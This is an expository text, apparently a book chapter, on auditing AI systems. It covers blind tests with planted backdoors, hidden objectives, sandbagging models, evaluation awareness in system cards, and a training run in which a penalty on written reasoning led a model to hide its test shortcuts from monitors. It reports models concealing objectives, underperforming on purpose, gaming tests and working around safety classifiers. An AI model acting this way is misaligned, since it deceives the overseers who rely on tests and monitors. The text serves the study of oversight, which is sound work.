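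The systems in these experiments also make errors much more often than a system that has passed extensive tests. In the first experiment, the system made a large mistake on two of the 12 apartments, whereas an operator of a well-tested system might accept thousands of good recommendations before the first bad one. By then the operator may have stopped checking, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did.

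Finally, the experiments measure what someone does with a single recommendation, and overriding it does not correct the system. A participant who realised that the formula overvalued bathrooms could lower her own estimate but could not get the formula changed, so the next person would see the same $350,000 for every bathroom.

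## Blind tests on neural networks with planted faults

In a blind test, one group trains a network to have a particular flaw, and a second group looks for the flaw without knowing what it is. As in the earlier experiments with planted faults, the first group can then check what the second group found and missed.

A blind test can also count false alarms if some of the networks are sound. Suppose one network in ten has a fault, and a search catches 80% of the faulty networks but also flags 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 networks, it flags 80 that are faulty and 180 that are sound, so fewer than a third of the flagged networks are faulty.

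The experimenters also decide whether searchers may only converse with a model, or may also read its training data or inspect its internal signals. To show that internal access helps, a tool has to beat the best method that works without that access, not just a searcher who only chats with the model.

### Hidden triggers in image networks

Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier for an early test of this kind, reported in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Each fault made the network give a wrong label when a certain trigger appeared. When a smiley-face sticker was added, the network labelled almost any picture a bullfrog. It labelled ordinary photographs containing a fork as cicadas 31% of the time. Its accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and an accuracy score does not reveal the triggers.

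The researchers first tried 16 kinds of heat map on pictures that contained a trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then tried nine methods that construct images to provoke a chosen wrong answer. An investigator can use these methods without already having a picture of the trigger.

A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The group that saw all nine sets did best, though by a margin that could be due to chance. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture.

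Images built to activate particular internal units were less useful than images built to activate the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually uses many units together to recognise a trigger, and that single units often also respond to irrelevant things. A real investigator would also not have a list of eight options that included the right answer.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

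The best-known blind test on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). During training, a program called a reward model often grades a language model's answers. The researchers trained a model to pursue high grades from such programs and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

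One of the teams' tools was the sparse autoencoder, the feature-splitting tool mentioned earlier. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active. Inspection can therefore help to expose an aim that a model conceals. But the teams also had other techniques, so their success does not show how much the autoencoders added. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no internal signals. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things the model hides when it speaks as the assistant.

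The game also gives little information about false alarms, because it did not include fault-free models designed to look suspicious. An investigator who expects a hidden objective and has only one model to examine cannot raise a false alarm by suspecting that model.

Human teams are hard to assemble, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can run such a search repeatedly. An investigator agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability succeeded at the auditing game only 13% of the time. Another agent, which Anthropic built to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

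### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench extends the method to 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that display it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

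The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
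| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internal signals, though all three require more control than an ordinary chat window allows. Most of their advantage came from a second AI model that wrote and ran many varied prompts. Without these prompts, the same techniques succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than plain conversation. The comparison with the internal tools is not quite even, because most of those tools read the target's signals on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which may not activate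 a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

The internal tools helped most where the search was easiest. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The hardest group combined example conversations with the stronger training, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points on those models.

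The internal tools look better in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one run out of 16 with conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals, raised the figure to 14. But two of the tools with automatic prompts raised it to 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write the user's messages led to success in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, again with the weaker training.

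The investigator did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering the signals for honesty often made the models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. A more capable investigator might use both kinds of tool better.

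AuditBench does not measure how much harm such false leads would do in practice. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an investigator who makes one right guess and nine wrong ones scores as well as one whose first guess is right.

### When a model's own explanation is false

A tool that examines a model's internals adds little if people can learn the model's rule by asking it. To separate what such tools add from what asking reveals, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts.

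An AI auditor saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
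| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| None, but a program votes among decision trees that fit the cases | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were true and was slightly harmful when they were false. Relevance patching, which traces how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, helped in all three conditions, but sparse autoencoders did not. Most of the tools that failed mainly picked up differences between the facts themselves, and hardly distinguished the facts the model used from those it ignored.

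In the last row, a program that never looked inside the model but knew that the rule was a decision tree did almost as well as relevance patching, which makes the advantage of internal access look smaller. A real auditor would rarely know the form of the rule, but could choose the cases and change one fact at a time, which Zhong and colleagues did not allow. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, the advantage of relevance patching over the cases alone fell from about ten points with three cases to less than five with ten.

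### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide which safeguards they need. These tests would be misleading if a model hid its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise examined whether investigators could detect sandbagging.

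One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests, and the other three were sound. The team also gave some of the models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal signals. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their results between the phases.

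| Model | Truth | Belief that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the investigators were right about one of the five models. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three sound ones. In the second phase they were right about two, still slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model. The percentages probably exaggerate their confidence, because they could win a point for a faulty model only by stating a belief of at least 90%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also warns that detection rates based on a single team and so few models are not reliable.

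The most instructive mistake was about Yew. The investigators had a small comparison model that they knew to be sound, and Yew was a copy of it with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so the ordinary errors of a small model looked deliberate.

Cedar is the clearest case in these tests where an internal method pointed to a fault that the investigators had missed in conversation and transcripts. They had trained the probes on the model's signals while it played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes indicated deception in many of the tests on Cedar, more consistently than on any other model. But the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on this, and named Cedar as the only model they were confident should be deployed.

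The investigators had reasons to doubt the probes. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab, a sound model, and the investigators could see this happening but could not correct for it. A check with deliberately poor answers showed that the probe on Oak had not learned to recognise sandbagging at all. A detector of unknown reliability is of limited use even when it is right, because nobody can tell that it is right.

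The most successful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test and measure how much its score rose, without reading the model's signals or conversing with it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, where a later trial raised the score by 35 points. The method also raised one of Baobab's scores by 10 points, and the investigators continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training more strongly for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

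Behavioural methods do much better when models do less to hide their faults. In a practice round of the same exercise with simpler models, the investigators raised no false alarms, caught one of two sandbagging models and moderately suspected the other. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, though not to evade an audit, and the other two were sound. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher then spent up to two hours on the results and judged all five models correctly.

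The automated tester alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

A narrow fault can escape behavioural tests more completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors detected none of the models with a planted loyalty when they did not know whom the model favoured, and only a few when they did.

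### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These results matter for real systems only if a tool that finds planted faults also finds faults that arise by accident. There is good reason to doubt this, because researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model intensively on one narrow subject, which can leave traces. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active in its internal signals even during unrelated conversations. An investigator can then find the secret by looking for active concepts that the conversation does not explain.

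Natural faults often lack such a trace. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. One model misread a short function that took two numbers named "max" and "min" and returned values from 2 to 11. The model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names had misled it, and when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 answers in 30 to one. This explanation involves only concepts already present in the conversation, so a search for unexplained concepts would not find it.

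The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use an interpretability tool. The tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the last of these, which describe internal signals in ordinary words. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, so a weak predictor is an unlikely explanation. Several of the researchers had helped to develop these tools, which makes the negative result somewhat more credible.

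The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated this link in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that they could score the predictions only because anyone can edit a prompt and see what happens, and that nobody needs an internal tool where this is possible. The tools might be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently recognised that it was being tested. The study also excluded methods that alter the internal signals, because these come close to running the experiment itself.

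The way researchers plant a fault also changes how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate was about 11% when the researchers had blended the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16% when a model had picked up the quirk by imitating another model that had it. A tool's high score on a single set of planted faults may therefore depend more on how researchers planted them than on how well the tool works.

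Defenders of planted faults can accept much of this. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on a simple fault in favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a harder one in a real system, which would make failures informative even though successes may not carry over. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about their own test. They agree that planted triggers are probably easier to find than real faults, but they doubt that failing to find them is strong evidence against a tool.

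Evidence now supports that caution, because planting a fault can also make the fault harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant faults often damages a model's other abilities. They examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate signals into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the tool showed its quirk (correlation 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's abilities, the logit lens tended to get better at recovering the hidden rule. The damage may therefore explain some of the tool's earlier failure, though a correlation cannot prove it.

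Planted faults can be harder to detect than natural ones for another reason. The UK institute's team trained its models directly to underperform and chose tests meant to defeat the investigators, much as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its reasoning, though it might also resist detection in ways that nobody planted.

So planted faults are not reliably easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a tool's success or failure on one set of faults may not carry over to another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on the same fault planted in several ways. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking that each model still converses and reasons like the original. They tried this with medical models that had learned a bias, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and again found that an auditor's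 success varied with how well the model had kept its original abilities through the training.

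## Reports from medicine, industry and AI laboratories

Researchers who plant faults can measure how many of them a search finds, but they can't be sure that planted faults resemble accidental ones. Reports from practice describe accidental faults in systems that people used or meant to use, but nobody knows how many other faults those people missed. Suppose 40 hospitals each study a model with a serious flaw, and only one notices it. That hospital may publish an account, while the other 39 have nothing to report because they don't know they missed anything. Someone searching the literature would then find one success and no failures, as if inspection always worked. A published case can prove that inspection is capable of finding a fault, but even many cases can't establish how often it does.

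### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions began testing whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Outpatient treatment would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, who could catch other infections in hospital.

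The project measured a model's accuracy as the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 0.86. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability, scored 0.77.

The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying, which is the opposite of what a doctor would expect. The pattern in the records was real because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.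 Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Suppose, for example, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The records show only the 5% death rate for asthma patients, so a model that predicts 5% for them looks accurate and a model that predicts 20% looks badly wrong. If a hospital uses the first model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will be among the first to go, and 20% of those sent home will die instead of 5%.

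Collecting more records would only confirm the 5%. The records contain the death rate for asthma patients who receive the usual care, while the hospital needs to know how many would die without it. Measuring that directly would require withholding care from patients at random, which would be unethical. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under the usual care. The fault is therefore a gap in the specification, which set the goal of predicting deaths accurately but left out the treatment that the predictions would change.

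The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients or deleting asthma from the inputs. But they rejected the networks because they could not know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

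Nobody looked inside the networks to confirm the assumption. An ordinary test that changed only the asthma input could have confirmed it, but the suspicion came from reading the rules.

The decision also made predictions less accurate, and Caruana and colleagues do not estimate the resulting harm. Given one patient who will die and one who will survive, logistic regression ranks the survivor as higher risk 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the networks. A hospital using it might send home more patients who needed to be admitted. London's warning that demanding explanations can lead to worse care applies here, though nobody could have compared this harm with the harm from using the networks without knowing what other faults the networks had.

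### Reading the same kind of records again

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They used a model that adds up separate effects, like the readable controller for the wind farm. Each patient's score is

score = baseline + effect of age + effect of asthma + … + effect of age and cancer together + …,

and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The model has 56 effects, 46 for single facts and ten for pairs. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and an effect of +1, such as that of a very high fever, raises this to about 23%.

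On held-out patients, this model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. Using a model that people could read did not reduce accuracy, at least on these records.

The curves again showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing those effects. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease. It explains that nobody noticed these effects in the 1990s because the rule-learning program produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

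This is a rare case in which we know what an earlier inspection missed. The project had recognised only one of four suspicious patterns (asthma, lung disease, chest pain and heart disease). The other three were found only because someone examined the data again with a different model. The researchers had been right to worry about faults they couldn't see in the networks, but they had also found only some of the suspicious patterns by reading the rules. Their logistic regression might have contained the same patterns, and someone would have had to check each weight to find out.

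The records also showed a heart rate of zero in 91% of cases, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the staff had entered zero whenever the rate was normal. If a hospital gave the model real readings of 70 or 80, it would be using the model in a range where it had no data. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this either, because the staff had recorded their heart rates in the same way.

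Other features of the curves are harder to interpret. The risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, through changes in activity or insurance. At 86, doctors may treat patients differently, or the jump may be an artefact. The researchers think the fall after 100 comes from having too few patients of that age. These guesses are sensible, but a reader can usually invent a plausible reason for any curve, so plausibility doesn't show that a reason is right. Caruana and colleagues propose retraining the model on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

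Repairing a fault also takes judgement. An expert can delete the effect of asthma or change it so that asthma raises the risk, but can't tell from the records how far to raise it. In the invented example, deleting the effect would give asthma patients an average risk of 10%, half the 20% risk they would face at home. Retraining the model without asthma as an input might be worse, because the model could then learn the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing. The held-out patients also received intensive care, so a correctly repaired model may score worse on them than the faulty one.

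Reading every curve is practical with 56 effects but not with thousands. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method, but it used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 effects. They examined only the six effects that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This can help a doctor understand a prediction, but it is a poor way to search for unknown faults, since a fault that affects pregnant women will not appear if none of the three patients is pregnant. For large models, the researchers recommend sorting the effects by importance. One measure they suggest is the largest contribution an effect makes for any single patient, which would at least keep a dangerous but rare effect from being ranked last.

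### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Image networks can learn a similar mistake, but they contain no short rule for a doctor to read. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Developers of such networks had often taken images of infected patients from one set of sources and images of uninfected patients from another. If every infected patient in the data comes from hospital A and every uninfected one from hospital B, a network can score perfectly by recognising the hospital, even on held-out images from the same two hospitals.

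When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, performance fell sharply. To find out why, they used heat maps and a program that redrew X-rays of infected patients to look like those of uninfected patients, and vice versa. Both methods pointed to features outside the lungs, such as the lettering staff place near the edge of the image.

The tests at other hospitals were enough to show that something was wrong, and the explanations then helped to identify the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can also pass such a test by using a shortcut that works at the new hospital too. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises the patient's position would do well at both and would fail only where staff work differently. An explanation could then reveal a fault that the outside test had missed. However,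 the researchers were already looking for shortcuts, and the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that heat maps are much less useful to people who aren't.

### What process engineers rely on

Industrial plants provide evidence of a different kind, about which systems people choose to use. In 2002 Desborough and Miller, who worked for the equipment maker Honeywell, reported on a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Of the controllers that regulate basic quantities such as a flow, a level or a temperature, 97% were of one type, called PID for "proportional, integral, derivative". If e is the present gap between the target and the measurement, a PID controller's output is

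K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of the gaps so far) + K₃ × (change in the gap since the last reading).

The tank controller u = −0.5x uses only the first term. The second term corrects small, persistent errors, and the third slows the correction when the gap is closing quickly. An engineer adjusts the controller by choosing three numbers.

Engineers also know how PID controllers fail. Suppose a tank starts cold and its heater runs at full power for an hour. The sum in the formula's second term keeps growing, and by the time the tank reaches its target, the sum is so large that the controller keeps heating until the tank has been too hot for a while. Engineers call this windup, and they can prevent it by freezing the sum whenever the heater is at its limit. A careful reader could work this out from the formula, but most engineers learn it from textbooks and colleagues. Their confidence in PID control therefore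 comes from decades of other people's failures as well as from the formula's simplicity.

PID control comes built into standard equipment, staff already know how to adjust it, and it is cheap and works adequately, which matters in a plant with thousands of controllers. It is also best suited to keeping one quantity near a target. In 2002 nobody was offering these plants a neural controller trained by modern reinforcement learning, so the engineers can't have rejected one. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that they chose PID control because they could understand it.

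Many refineries also run a more complex method, model predictive control, above the PID controllers. Like the online planner for the cart and pole, it recalculates the best sequence of moves at every step. An operator could not do this calculation by hand, but companies adopted the method because it saved money. Engineers can check its written model of the plant and its limits, so it is far less opaque than a neural network. Its use suggests that companies will accept a controller whose individual moves are hard to follow if the savings are large enough and specialists understand the method.

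A simple formula did not guarantee good control either. Desborough and Miller judged that only about a third of PID controllers performed acceptably. More than a third were not controlling anything, because operators had switched them to manual or their outputs were stuck at a limit. An expert could have read any of these controllers and corrected many, but a plant may have thousands of them and few people with time to inspect them.

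To find out whether engineers choose readable controllers out of trust or habit, someone would have to offer them a readable controller and an opaque one with the same price and performance, and see which they chose. Bruninx and colleagues do not base their explanation of why opaque controllers are rare on wind farms on such a comparison.

### Inspecting language models before release

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes how they tested it. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described how it inspected the model's internals to study whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The researchers used probes to look for this recognition in the model's internal signals. They also suppressed the signals and repeated some of the tests, including scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Nanda cited this research as an example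 of a simple method that worked.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes wider use of interpretability. Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs (diagrams of how internal features influence one another and the output) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to a polemical blog post, *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, suppressing the signals for "I know I'm being tested" made the model misbehave more, especially by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic released the model anyway, with safeguards.

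If this account is right, the finding matters a great deal, because some of the model's good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. But altering signals can have side effects, such as the false confessions in the AuditBench experiments. To rule this out, researchers would need to suppress unrelated signals of the same strength and check that behaviour didn't worsen by a similar amount. The release does not show that Anthropic ignored the result, since misbehaviour can increase and still be rare.

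Anthropic continued this work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company had previously looked only for cases where the model wrote that it was in a test. This time it also searched the internal signals for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so, and studied what happened when researchers suppressed that recognition.

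The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). A score of 6 or more means that internal signals link the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to the card, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this score. The table compares Mythos 5.2 with two earlier models and gives Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions.

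| Model | Card published | Transcripts in which recognising a test shaped a choice | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% | very low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% | low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% | low |

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misconduct in ten, and recognising the test shaped a choice in 430 others. If the model would have behaved just as well outside a test, the rate of misconduct is 1%. If recognition was all that prevented misconduct in those 430, the rate is 44%. The truth is probably much closer to 1%, but the share of transcripts alone cannot establish that.

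The 43% figure is also only as reliable as the tools and the judge. Karvonen and colleagues found that the output of such tools hardly ever includes an explicit link between a cause and a behaviour, so a judge that sees signs of a test and an ordinary choice in the same transcript might assume that the first caused the second. Researchers could check this by changing the details that make a scenario look like a test and seeing whether the choice changes.

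### What weight inspection had in the decisions

The alignment assessments in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 run 40 to 50 pages, of which four or five cover the model's internals. In both cards, these pages are in the section on the assessment's reliability, next to checks for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic uses inspection there mainly to check whether the behavioural tests can be trusted.

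Behaviour seems to have mattered more than inspection of internals for the risk ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates the risk "very low" because the model showed no worrying new properties and was no better at covert action than expected. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. With Mythos 5.2, the share of transcripts affected by test recognition rose from 35% to 43%, but the rating stayed at "low". The summaries of the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards give the main evidence on alignment and mention no results from internals. Inspection may still have influenced the decisions, but the published reasoning does not show that it changed any of them.

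In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newest card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and tentatively agrees with the "low" rating. His complaint suggests that for inspection to count for more in release decisions, the company would need to state in advance what result would delay a release. The investigators in the UK institute's sandbagging exercise, who did not act on their probes' warnings about Cedar, also had no such criterion set in advance.

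Anthropic also monitored its staff's everyday use of Mythos 5.1, outside any test, and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own. A model has less reason to treat ordinary work as a test, so this evidence partly answers the worry that models can recognise tests. However, it covers only behaviour the monitors can recognise and the kinds of work Anthropic's staff do.

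As with the hospitals, an outsider cannot calculate a success rate from these documents. The company that wants to release the model chooses the tools, interprets the results and decides what to publish. Any fault that its tools missed won't appear in the card.

### Training that changes the explanation

Developers can also look for faults by reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but models often mention in it that they are taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In October 2026 Google described how training can destroy this evidence. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security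 Report* (2026).

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a drop of more than half, while the solutions suggested that shortcuts had increased by about a quarter. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that number rose in line with the signs in its solutions, it would have reached 1,260. A better monitor, one that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, would have missed 112 shortcuts at the start and about 459 later. The number mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so most of the drop in suspicious words would reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts rather than a reduction in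 how many it mentioned.

Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is simple. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the second option keeps any reward the shortcut still earns.

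An explanation is useful evidence only if faulty and sound systems tend to produce different explanations. Training a system to make its explanation look good removes that difference without necessarily fixing the fault. The trainers need not intend this. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote their misleading explanations on purpose, but Google's penalty reached the reasoning by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

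Avoiding the penalty solves only part of the problem, because some models can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at this, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is even better at this than current models, but nobody knew that when it was released because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

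The same risk would arise if developers trained a model until a probe on its internal signals no longer detected deception, since the model might learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Editing a readable model is safer in this respect. When an expert redraws the asthma curve in the pneumonia model, the predictions change because the curve is part of the calculation. But if someone then retrains the model on the old records, it may instead learn a lower risk for wheezing or chronic lung disease, because patients in intensive care survived, and an expert who checks only the asthma curve will not notice.
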